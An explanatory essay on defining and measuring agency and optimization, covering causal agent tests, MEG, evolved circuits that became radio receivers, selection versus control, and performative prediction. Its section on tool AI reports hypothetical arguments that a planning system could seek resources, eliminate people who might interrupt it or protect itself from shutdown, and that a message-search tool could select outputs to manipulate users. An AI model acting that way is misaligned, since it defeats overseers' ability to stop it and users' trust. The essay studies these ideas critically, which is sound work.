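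### A rock in a pipe

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticizes tests that consider only what a system actually does, because they may mistake an accidental success for the pursuit of a goal. For example, a rock might happen to be exactly the right size to block a water pipe. The paper proposes asking what the system would do if its actions had different consequences. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and water would run past it. But a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. The paper defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

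In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese either by not slipping when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left. The probability of this is

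pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

An experimenter can now change the ice, the cheese or both:

| p | q | Cheese if it tries to go right | Cheese if it tries to go left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | right |

If the mouse's choices follow the last column, it is an agent. If it always goes right, it may still often get the cheese in the first situation, but it succeeds in the same way as the rock.

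The mouse must have a chance to find out about the change, for example by learning over many trials. If the experimenter secretly moves the cheese in a single trial, even a mouse that wants the cheese will go to the wrong square.

The test can also distinguish a goal from a means. Suppose the experimenter starts handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, because its position no longer affects whether it gets any. A mouse that likes the right-hand square for its own sake will keep adjusting.

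Flint's definition depends on whether a system recovers when someone changes its state, while Kenton and colleagues test whether it adapts when someone changes what its actions do. For example, a program that uses a sensor and a motor to move a lever to 1.414 centimetres will move it back if someone pushes it. But if someone reverses the motor's wires, each command moves the lever the wrong way. Starting at 1 centimetre, the lever goes to 0.8, then 0.58, and continues towards zero.

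A thermostat has the same limitation. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will turn it on whenever the room is too cold and make the room colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count an existing thermostat as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Similarly, they count the training process of most reinforcement learning systems as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer changes after training. MENACE, the matchbox machine, would also need further training to adapt if the players agreed that three in a row now loses. Without someone to add and remove beads, it would keep playing for three in a row.

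### Measuring goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives only a yes or no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure of degree, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They criticize the causal test, which two of them also worked on, for requiring someone to label certain variables, such as p and q, as "mechanisms" without defining what a mechanism is. Removing these labels can change the test's result for the same mouse from agent to non-agent.

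MEG returns to Dennett's idea that ascribing a goal is justified if it helps with prediction. The procedure starts with a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. For every level of success that a system could achieve, it finds the policy that achieves this level but is otherwise as random as possible. These policies assume nothing about the system except that it pursues the goal with a certain amount of skill. MEG is the amount by which the best of them outperforms random guessing as a prediction of the system's choices:

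MEG = max E[ Σ ( ln π′(d | o) − ln(1/n) ) ].

Here d is a decision, o is what the system observes before making it, n is the number of options, and π′(d | o) is the probability that a policy π′ gives to d after observing o. The average E is over the system's actual behaviour, the sum is over its decisions, and the maximum is over the policies π′.

MacDermott and colleagues' mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Suppose getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The policies π′ then go towards the cheese with probability

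e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β is 0 for a mouse that moves at random and grows with skill. The best prediction has β = ln 2, which makes this probability 0.8, so

MEG = 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the second mouse a negative score instead.

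They also prove that MEG is zero for any utility function that the system's decisions can't affect. Suppose a mouse turns right when it hears rain and left when it doesn't, and someone suggests that its goal is rain. Every policy leads to the same amount of rain, so the only candidate for π′ is the completely random one, which predicts the mouse's turns no better than guessing. The mouse therefore scores zero for this goal, even though its behaviour depends entirely on the rain.

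In a larger experiment, an agent crosses a windy grid of 40 squares next to a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the target from one square to four, the best policy's score for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More policies do well when the target is large, so doing well is weaker evidence of a goal, much as an easy outcome scores few bits on Yudkowsky's measure. When a program searched for the best-fitting utility function instead, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The best policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so it looked as if its goal was to reach only those.

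Like Orseau and colleagues' test, MEG depends only on what the system does in the circumstances the researchers consider, so the rock can get a high score. Suppose someone treats its size as a choice among ten sizes, only one of which fits the pipe. The rock has that size, so it scores ln 10, or about 2.3, the maximum for ten options. If the pipe instead comes in ten equally common widths and the rock stays the same, the rock fits one pipe in ten, no better than a random choice, and its score falls to zero. A test of behaviour can therefore agree with the causal test if it covers enough different circumstances. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying a system under interventions might separate its true goals from accidental ones.

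### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from a machine's internal workings and ask whether someone can consistently interpret the machine as solving a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process. This is a decision problem in which the decision-maker earns rewards but can't see the full state of the world. For example, a mouse faces a POMDP when it can smell cheese but doesn't know where the cheese is.

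The interpretation assigns a belief to each internal state of the machine, meaning a probability for each possible state of the world. When the machine receives an input, its new internal state must stand for the belief that Bayes' rule would give. Its output must also be the best action for its current belief. If m is the internal state, ψ(m) the belief, ω(m) the output and π* the best policy, this means

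ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)).

Their example uses a decision problem that Edward Sondik published in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the world is in state 1 and not in state 2. The machine outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. Suppose m is 0.5, so the output is 2. In Sondik's problem, the world is then in state 1 at the next step with probability 0.45. The machine's next input is 1 with probability 0.9 if the world is in state 1, and with probability 0.4 if it is in state 2. If the input is 1, Bayes' rule gives a new belief of

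(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648.

The machine does not use probabilities of this kind. In this case its rule replaces m with 9/5 − 72/(5m + 60), which also equals 0.648.

Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to be consistent, but they need not be correct. Whether an interpretation exists depends only on the machine, not on its surroundings or origin. A machine might therefore solve a decision problem about a world that doesn't exist. They also allow interpretations in which a machine with no outputs takes actions, which then "remain confined to the interpretation". So their test can't settle whether a machine steers its actual surroundings.

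Without further restrictions, the test is also very easy to pass, for much the same reason that Putnam's rock could run any program. Any machine that follows deterministic rules passes if the hidden state of the world is defined as an exact copy of the machine's internal state, and the reward is 1 whenever the machine produces the output that it does in fact produce in that state. The machine's belief about the copy is then always right, and its output is always the best one. Biehl and Virgo apply the word "agent" to the machine together with a decision problem, so the result depends on which problem someone picks. If the hidden state has to be the temperature of the actual room, a consistent interpretation is much harder to find and much more informative.

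### Frames and beholders

Two papers in 2025 argued that such tests can't give an objective verdict. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) varies the mouse example so that acting at random is as good as any other way of seeking cheese. In one version the grid has no cheese, in another a stone craves cheese but can't move, and in a third the mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures like MEG fail to separate having a goal from being able to reach it.

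This is a good objection to MEG as a measure of wanting, because a hungry mouse in an empty grid may want cheese very much and still score zero. But zero is the right score for a measure of steering, because the mouse isn't steering any cheese.

Their objection about the precision of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can rule out some possibilities, for example by replacing the cheese with bread, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that real agents interact. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's strategy, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

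They doubt that looking inside a system avoids these problems. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They think this is because a network can implement the same goal in many ways. The result is only limited evidence against looking inside, because the researchers who found plans in the Sokoban network mostly studied its activity during a game, which is often easier to interpret than raw weights.

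Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a formal model fits a system, and doesn't reveal a property of the system itself. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* reaches a similar conclusion from a standard definition of agency. By this definition, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. The paper argues that an observer has to make a separate commitment for each of these conditions, and calls the four commitments together a reference frame:

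| Commitment | Example of a difficulty |
|---|---|
| Where the boundary is | A stick can count as part of the person who uses it. |
| What counts as the source of an action | A wrecking ball makes a wall fall, but whether a system causes its own action can depend on which variables the model includes. |
| What counts as a meaningful goal | One could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock. |
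| What counts as adapting | A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, but always the same output for the same input. |

The paper describes these choices as arbitrary and leaves open how people should make them. But a verdict can be relative to a frame without being arbitrary. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and to work out when she will arrive, she needs her speed relative to the ground. Similarly, someone who asks whether a machine steers the temperature of a room has already chosen much of the frame, because the temperature has to be among the variables and the room has to be outside the boundary.

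Experiments can also expose a bad choice of variables. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables are in the model. If someone leaves out the cheese, their procedure will identify the mouse's position as its goal. If the experimenter then moves the cheese and the mouse starts going left, the experimenter can tell that the model was incomplete.

More data can also reduce the influence of the observer's assumptions. After the triangle took ten steps along the corridor with 100 balloons, the probability that it was an agent was only 21 percent. If the corridor is longer and the triangle continues straight ahead for 30 steps, the probability rises to 64 percent.

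Some disagreements will remain, because neither experiments nor the original question can settle every choice. For example, no experiment can show whether a thermostat's designers should count as part of the system, but the answer often depends on what someone wants to know. A homeowner about to replace the heater with a cooler needs to know that the thermostat won't adapt by itself. Someone who wants to know why thermostats turn the heater on in the cold has to consider their designers. The verdict becomes arbitrary only if people choose the frame afterwards to get the answer they want, as Putnam did when he labelled the rock's states.

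### The carpenter's solver and the room

Suppose someone connects the carpenter's linear program solver to a room, so that the number of tables sets a heater's power and the number of chairs sets a fan's speed. The solver outputs 3 and 2, and the room warms up. If someone swaps the connections or replaces the heater with a cooler, the solver still outputs 3 and 2, because its calculation uses no information about the room. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the solver is not an agent with respect to the room.

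The tests based on behaviour should agree, as long as nobody picks the goal after seeing the outputs. "Always output 3 and 2" completely describes the device, and adding a goal for the room would not improve the description. MEG is zero if the outputs have no effect on the room. With the heater and fan connected, someone could invent a utility function that is highest when the heater is at 3 and the fan is at 2, and the solver would get the maximum score. But if the goal is a comfortable room, and the weather varies so that each possible output is best equally often, the solver does no better than chance and scores zero.

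The solver does pass the causal test with respect to the score 30x + 20y in the carpenter's problem. If someone changes the price of a chair in the problem to 40 dollars, the output changes to 0 and 5. The solver adapts to how its output affects the score, much as the mouse adapts to how its moves affect its chances of getting the cheese. But if the price of chairs goes up in the shops and nobody enters the new price, the output stays the same.

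This gives a more precise version of Skalse's distinction. An optimizer_1's output changes if someone changes how that output affects a formal score, whereas an optimizer_2's output changes if someone changes how that output affects the surroundings and the system has a chance to learn about the change. A thermostat can't learn, so it meets the second condition only if we include its designers as part of the system.

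### What a system's history adds

On their own, the thermostat and the solver both fail to adapt when someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but their histories differ. If all heaters had cooled rooms, the thermostat's designers would have made it switch on when the room was hot, but programmers would have written the same solver even if computers cooled the air. The solver's effect on the air did not influence its design, so it remains a side effect even when we include the solver's history.

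Researchers can sometimes rerun a system's training with a change. They could retrain the Sokoban network in a version of the game where the command for "left" moves the player right. The network would presumably learn to give the opposite commands, because the training rewards results on the board.

A system's history can also reveal steering that is hard to see in the finished system. Kenton and colleagues discuss a program that recommends content to people. One proposal for making such programs safer is to have them maximize the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks. Earlier researchers had argued that the program then has no incentive to change people's opinions. According to Kenton and colleagues, this depends on where the model came from. If engineers built it from records of how people reacted to earlier recommendations, it may already reflect how recommendations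 change people's opinions. If people's opinions changed in a different way, the engineers would have ended up with a different model, and the program would recommend different things. By the causal test, the program and its training together are then influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. (If the engineers keep retraining the model, its own recommendations also start to affect the records.)

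There is a case for leaving a system's history out of the definition, as Biehl and Virgo do. Suppose a storm happened to assemble a switch that turns on a heater whenever the room gets cold. Neither the switch nor the storm would adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, so by Kenton and colleagues' test there is no agent here, even if we include the history. But the switch would keep the room as warm as a factory-made thermostat would, and would respond the same way if someone opened a window. We can predict that response just from how the switch works now. The history matters more when someone changes what the switch controls, because a manufacturer can redesign its thermostats for coolers and a storm can't.

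## A circuit that evolved into a radio receiver

A computer program can assemble circuits by changing them at random and keeping the ones that do best in a test. Paul Layzell, an engineer at the University of Sussex, used this method to look for an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, report that some of the resulting circuits were instead radio receivers that relayed signals from nearby computers.

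### From random switches to an oscillator

The circuits ran on a board that Layzell (1998) describes in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*. It has about 1,500 electronic switches, which can connect plug-in components in roughly 10⁴²⁰ ways, and a computer can set them all in about a millisecond. The oscillator's components were ten transistors. An ordinary oscillator gets its timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. Layzell wanted a circuit that would oscillate at 25 kilohertz (25,000 cycles per second) without capacitors.

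The search program was a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) describes the usual steps. The program represents each candidate as a string of numbers and starts with a random set of strings. It scores every candidate, then makes a new generation mostly from the strings that did well. It changes some digits at random and swaps parts between pairs of strings. For example, cutting 110010 and 001101 after the second digit and swapping the ends gives 111101 and 000010. In this experiment, the strings determined which switches were on, and Layzell's program also carried the best string over unchanged to the next generation.

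To score a circuit, the computer set the switches, waited 5 milliseconds and then took 20 samples of the output over 2 milliseconds. Let a be the average strength of the output, f its average frequency, and f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies among the samples. With a target frequency f_t of 25 kilohertz, the score was

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_t − |f_t − f|)

if f was above 60 hertz, and only a otherwise. The constant k makes the second part of the score equal to 3 for a perfectly steady signal at the target frequency. An unsteady signal scores less because f_min is then smaller than f_max. The 60-hertz limit kept the program from rewarding circuits that picked up the hum of the mains supply, which is 50 hertz in Britain.

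Randomly connected transistors hardly ever oscillate, so in preliminary experiments that rewarded only oscillation, the search had nothing to improve on. Layzell therefore also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started.

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator that came within 1 percent of the target frequency and had an output of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell couldn't explain exactly how these circuits worked. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent. A simulated version didn't oscillate, even though it included the small stray capacitances they expected in the real circuit.

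### The radio

Some other circuits also got high scores, but an oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating stably. Their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The waves were apparently steady enough to earn a good score during the 2 milliseconds of sampling, about 50 cycles at the target frequency. For instance, a signal that averaged 22 kilohertz and varied between 20 and 25 would earn 3 × 0.8 × 22/25, or about 2.1 out of a possible 3, on the second part of the score.

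To pick up radio waves, a circuit needs an aerial and an input with high impedance, which draws almost no current. The metal tracks printed on the board served as the aerial and led to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. The researchers confirmed the input's sensitivity by observing that the output voltage rose when a person's hand came near, stayed high while the hand was there, and fell if the person was earthed.

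The evidence that the signal came from the computers is less direct. Bird and Layzell state this as fact, but their paper doesn't describe switching the computers off to test it.

Layzell's score excluded mains hum but otherwise did not depend on where a signal came from. The circuit therefore broke no rule in the score, although the journalist Sam Williams wrote in Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) that it had cheated.

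### Cells with no connection to the output

A few years earlier, Adrian Thompson, also at Sussex, had evolved a circuit that distinguishes a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the experiment, which used a 10-by-10 corner of a programmable chip whose cells normally act as logic gates. Thompson gave the circuit no clock, even though the tones' periods are about 100,000 times as long as the few nanoseconds a cell takes to respond. A string of 1,800 bits specified the cells' settings and connections, and each generation contained 50 strings. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other.

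Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 of the 100 did, and some of those had no connected path to the output, so an engineer reading the circuit diagram would have removed them as useless. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked throughout the 10-degree range in which it had evolved, but made occasional errors when a light bulb warmed the chip to 43 °C or a cool breeze lowered it to 23.5 °C. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its performance fell by about 7 percent. After another 100 generations there, the search found a perfect circuit again.

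### What a simulation would have left out

Both searches could use physical effects that nobody had described to them, because the score came from a measurement. Suppose g is a candidate string. A simulation scores it as

S(M(g)),

where M is a model that calculates the circuit's output. Layzell and Thompson in effect scored it as

S(P(g, e)),

where P is the output of the real circuit and e stands for its physical circumstances, including the temperature, the individual transistors and the radio waves in the room. If something in e makes one string score higher than another, the genetic algorithm will favour that string. The program needs no concept of a radio wave to do this, since it only compares scores. Much of what e covers is the kind of physical detail that an implementation map leaves out.

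The drawback is that the search adapts circuits to the particular e it tests them in. Thompson planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A string that relied on one chip's peculiarities would then score lower than a string that worked on all of them.

Bird and Layzell argue that evolving a new kind of sensor in a simulation is practically impossible. A programmer has to specify how each feature of the simulated environment affects the device, and can include only the features that seem relevant if the calculation is to stay manageable. The possible interactions are therefore fixed before the search begins. Nobody trying to evolve an oscillator would have thought to simulate the radio waves from a nearby computer. Bird and colleagues compare a simulated search to spelling new words with a fixed alphabet, to which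 a physical search can add letters.

Bird and Layzell know of one earlier device that developed new sensors in a comparable way. In 1958, the British cybernetician Gordon Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a current between them. Threads of iron grew where the most current flowed and dissolved where none did. Pask rewarded useful behaviour by increasing the current, which allowed more growth. He trained the dish to distinguish a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one in about half a day, although he had not designed any part of it to respond to sound.

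The argument against simulation is convincing about discovering such effects, but a simulation may still be able to reproduce one that someone already knows about. Layzell had earlier evolved a NOT gate, a circuit that gives a high output for a low input and vice versa. It worked almost perfectly, but stopped if anyone unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe it. The gate had no other path to 0 volts, so its current was returning through the oscilloscope. When he simulated the gate with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, the simulation worked. Similarly, a programmer could add radio waves to a simulated laboratory and might then evolve a simulated radio, but only after thinking of radio waves.

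### The search, the instruments and the circuit

Bird told Salon that he sees the evolved radio as an "intuition pump", Dennett's term for a vivid thought experiment that shapes how people approach a problem. The example can also mislead people who treat the whole experiment as one clever machine. The search program, the measuring apparatus and the finished circuit did different things, and only the program was an optimizer.

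The program is an optimizer_1 because it searches through strings for one with a high score. Unlike the SAT solver, it gets its feedback from outside the computer. If someone rewired the board so that a 1 opened a switch instead of closing it, the program would breed different strings and could still find circuits that scored well. It would therefore pass Kenton and colleagues' test of adapting when its outputs have different consequences. If the boundary goes around the computer, the program is also an optimizer_2, because it steers the configuration of the switches and, through them, the readings from the board.

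The measuring apparatus included a converter that turned the output's frequency into a voltage for the computer to read. The converter gives the same reading for the same signal, whatever produced it, and selects nothing, so it isn't an optimizer. But it helps determine what the program optimizes. Layzell wanted an oscillator, but the program searched for any switch settings that produced the right readings for 2 milliseconds.

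Sometimes the instruments produce part of the score. In Thompson's experiment, an electronic integrator added up the circuit's output voltage during each tone, and the score depended on the difference between the two tones. The integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so a circuit that only copied its input to its output got a small score it should not have. The search got stuck on such circuits until Thompson corrected the formula to give them zero.

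The finished radio doesn't compare candidates or calculate a score, so it isn't an optimizer_1. It responds to its surroundings, but its responses don't bring anything closer to a target. If the computers' signal had shifted to 30 kilohertz, the radio would presumably have relayed that frequency.

The genuine oscillators are little better at correcting disturbances. If someone swaps the transistors, the frequency changes and nothing restores it. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, apparently because of a tiny fluctuation in the power supply. They worked again after the computer reset the switches, whether the iron was on or off. Like the bottle cap, these circuits are products of optimization that don't optimize anything themselves.

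### Exploiting an environment

The search exploited the radio waves in the room, because they raised the scores of some circuits and so affected which strings survived. But it didn't optimize the waves, since the circuits didn't make the computers transmit more steadily or at a frequency closer to 25 kilohertz.

Switching off the computers would test both claims. If Bird and Layzell are right about the source of the signal, the radio's score would fall, confirming that it was exploiting the computers. Neither the radio nor the search program would do anything to get them switched on again. The program would move on to other strings, perhaps including some that encode genuine oscillators.

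Steering requires influence in both directions between a program and its environment. The radio waves affected which circuits the search program selected, but the program did not cause or change the waves. In this respect, exploitation is the reverse of a side effect such as the heat from a SAT solver, which the solver produces but which does not affect its search.

Jason Lohn, who led a group working on evolvable systems at NASA's Ames Research Center, gave Salon another example. Researchers sometimes power an evolving circuit through a faulty wire by mistake, and when they repair the wire, many of the most promising circuits stop working. "Evolution doesn't want to see that wire fixed," Lohn said. The repair does lower the circuits' scores, but the circuits do nothing to prevent or undo it, as an optimizer steering the state of the wire would.

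Because the circuits were scored physically, the search could in principle have started to steer the nearby computer as well as exploit it. Suppose one of Layzell's circuits had disturbed the computer in a way that made the computer's radio signal steadier. The circuit's score would have risen, and the program would have kept its string for the same reason it kept the radio's. A circuit of ten transistors was unlikely to do this, and there is no evidence that any did. A search in a simulation without radio waves could never have rewarded such a circuit.

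### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Abram Demski, 2019) divides optimization into two loosely defined kinds. A selection process, such as simulated annealing, repeatedly constructs and evaluates candidates, and only its final choice matters. A control process acts in a single situation and cannot go back. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which makes only one flight, so each turn affects both the result and the remaining options.

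He introduced the distinction partly because Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power suits selection much better than control. A selection process has an explicit set of options and an explicit scoring rule, so we can compare its final choice with a random one. To apply the measure to the missile, someone has to decide which other flights were possible and how the missile would have flown without guidance.

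Selection and control often occur together. A chess program controls the course of one game, but selects each move from many that it examines internally. Engineers also use selection to design controllers, for example by training a robot's software on many simulated attempts before it acts in the real world.

Layzell's genetic algorithm seems to be a case of selection, since it tries many circuits and only the final one matters. Thompson's program ran roughly 250,000 five-second tests in a space of about 10⁵⁴² possible strings. But every test was also a physical event in the laboratory, which gave the search some features of control.

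A bad trial on physical hardware can do lasting harm. Some settings of the evolvable motherboard would connect the power lines directly to each other and could burn out its switches, whereas a short circuit in a simulation would only get a bad score. Layzell calculated that a supply of no more than 2.5 volts would protect the switches.

Earlier steps can also affect later results. According to Demski, a typical selection process can try any option at any time, and the quality of an option doesn't depend on what the process tried before. On the motherboard, the oscillator that was sensitive to the soldering iron failed if the computer set its switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell thought the oscillator needed some initial condition, such as an electric charge, that only the original order produced. The same string could therefore be good or bad depending on what had happened just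 before. Thompson reset his chip before each test to remove anything left over from the previous one.

A later essay, *Control vs Selection*, illustrates selection with a device that lets someone search for a target by teleporting to any point in space and back. The motherboard can switch to almost any circuit, but without a reset it may not fully return to its previous state. The essay also associates selection with work done in the optimizer's mind rather than in the real world. Layzell's program, however, had no model of a circuit, so it had to evaluate circuits on the board.

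Demski considers several ways to make the distinction sharper. One depends on how hard it is to test an option. If testing takes almost no effort, a search can check every option, but if testing is impossible, the system has to commit to one option untested, as a controller does. Hardware evolution lies in between, because each test takes time and may damage something. Another proposal is that only the end result matters in selection, while every result along the way matters in control. Demski finds this the best definition so far but gives natural selection as a counterexample, since it selects among organisms while they are living their actual lives.

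He ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, though he says he is still somewhat confused. His suggestion fits the radio well. The search program used the 2-millisecond measurement as one evaluation among many, while the circuit on the board was judged only on that performance, and it did well. Someone would have to switch the circuit on in a room without computers to find out whether it was any use as an oscillator.

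## A predictor whose forecasts change what it predicts

Layzell's search for an oscillator exploited radio waves without affecting them. But when people act on a program's forecasts, the program can affect the same world it gets its data from. A forecast of heavy traffic on one road sends drivers to another, and the resulting traffic becomes data for the next forecast. Could such a program come to steer the world through its answers, even though it only calculates and displays them?

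### Tools and agents

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. *Superintelligence 16*, a post for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes his argument at length. Google Maps scores possible routes by features such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. Karnofsky called this kind of software a tool. A tool calculates which action would do best on some measure and summarizes the result for a person, whereas an agent also carries out the action. He thought an AI running as a tool would be far safer because it would have no reason to trick its users.

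Bostrom doubted that the two would remain separate. *Two senses of “optimizer”* quotes a passage in which he argues that software could cause trouble while it is still searching for an answer. A sophisticated search may manage itself intelligently, and the machine may then begin to seem more like an agent, with plans to acquire computers and eliminate anyone who might interrupt it.

Skalse objected that the argument doesn't explain the step from software that optimizes its own calculations, a strong optimizer_1, to software that pursues resources in the outside world, an optimizer_2. A reader suggested that people find the step plausible because evolution ran as usual for a long time and then suddenly there were humans on the moon. Skalse answered that evolution selects organisms for how well they optimize their environment, not for how well they solve computational problems, so it is unclear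 what evolution shows about solvers.

The complaint seems fair, though limited. A SAT solver can manage its own search by choosing which variable to try first, but it is then choosing only among variables, so getting another computer isn't an option. Bostrom's conclusion follows if the software's plans can include physical actions, if it can predict their effects, and if the machine carries out the plan it picks. But a machine with all these features is already an agent in Karnofsky's sense. Filling the gap requires explaining how a system without them could come to steer anything. The three main proposals are that someone may carry out the system's answers, that the answers may change the data it receives later, and that training may turn it into a different kind of system.

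### When someone carries out the answer

In a comment, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, imagined giving a powerful SAT solver a formula that encodes the dynamics of the world. A small formula of this kind could describe a water tank. Let v mean that someone opens a valve, p that someone turns on a pump, and f that the tank is full an hour later. The formula requires that f be true exactly when v and p are both true, and that f be true. The only solution is 111, meaning that all three variables are true. If the user opens the valve and turns on the pump, the tank fills.

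Shah thought that such a solver would be both kinds of optimizer if it also acted in the world. In the water tank example, whether the system counts as an optimizer of its environment depends on where we draw its boundary. The solver and the user together steer the water level, but the solver runs the same search whether or not anyone reads the answer. If someone drills a hole in the tank, the solver will keep printing 111 until a person changes the formula.

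The solver selects 111 based on the formula for the valves and pumps, and its calculation doesn't include the effect of printing 111. *Superintelligence 16* uses this difference to suggest how a tool could avoid deceiving its users. The tool could search for a plan that would produce many paperclips if the user carried it out, or for a message that would lead to many paperclips once the user had read it. Suppose one plan would make 1,000 paperclips but sounds so bad that nobody would agree to it, while another would make 600 and sounds harmless. The search over plans outputs the first plan, which the user rejects. The search over messages outputs the second, because only this search selects its output for its effect on the user.

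A user may carry out a plan without noticing a harmful detail, so the search over plans isn't completely safe. But the search doesn't favour plans whose harmful details are hard to notice.

A commenter on Skalse's post argued that the most useful solvers would not stay so limited. People want a cure for cancer that is cheap, painless and acceptable to the public. To find one, a system has to model how people will react, and the better the model, the more likely it is to include the system itself. The model may then represent that nobody gets cured if someone turns the system off five minutes before it finishes. The commenter concluded that such a system would start to protect itself. Skalse found it quite plausible that a system for producing plans would behave like an optimizer_2, but pointed out that this doesn't make the two concepts the same.

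The commenter's argument gives a good reason to expect solvers with richer models of the world, but a weaker reason to expect them to protect themselves, because a search over possible drugs can use a fact about the off switch only if some drugs affect the switch. The danger grows if the system also chooses what to do while it searches. *Superintelligence 16* mentions a more ordinary pressure toward letting software act directly: if people are slow and scarce compared with AI, their employers may stop asking them to approve each action.

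### Retraining on the results

One member of the reading group imagined a later version of Google Maps that sends drivers along different routes to prevent traffic jams and learns from their trips. If the program ignored unfinished trips, it might learn to recommend roads with more accidents. Nobody has to hand over control to the program in this case, because its recommendations already affect the data it learns from.

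*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of feedback mathematically. In the paper, a prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank estimates that a customer is likely to default, it may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose a small restaurant posts a forecast of how many people will eat there each evening, and updates it every week. People like busy restaurants, so a higher forecast attracts more of them. More of them also book ahead, so the numbers vary less. If the forecast is t, the number of diners has a mean of 10 + 0.5t and a variance of 30 − t, for forecasts below 30. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The average squared error of the forecast, which Perdomo and colleagues would call its performative risk, is

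L(t) = (30 − t) + (10 − 0.5t)².

The first part is the variance, and the second is the squared difference between the forecast and the mean.

Every week, the program retrains, which means that it replaces its forecast with the one that would have had the smallest average error on the previous week's data. Under squared error, this is always the previous week's mean. Starting from 0, the forecasts go to 10, 15 and 17.5, and each step halves the distance to 20:

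| Forecast | Mean number of diners | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 130 |
| 10 | 15 | 20 | 45 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 15 | 21.25 |
| 17.5 | 18.75 | 12.5 | 14.06 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 22 | 21 | 8 | 9 |

At 20, the forecast equals the mean, so retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable, because it is the best forecast for the data it produces. But 22 has the smallest error in the table, so a program that accounts for its own effect on the diners picks 22, which they would call performatively optimal. This forecast is one too high on average, which adds 1 to the error, but it reduces the variance by 2. If the program then returned to ordinary retraining, its forecast would drop to 21, then 20.5, and continue towards 20.

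Both programs change how many people come to the restaurant, but only the program that picks 22 selects its forecast for that effect. The retrained program treats last week's diners as given and never compares the crowds that different forecasts would attract. If someone overwrites its forecast with 5, the forecast still returns to 20, and the average number of diners returns to its earlier level. The program and the diners together are therefore an optimizing system in Flint's sense. Steering requires more than influence in both directions, since the retrained program and the diners influence each other but the program doesn't steer.

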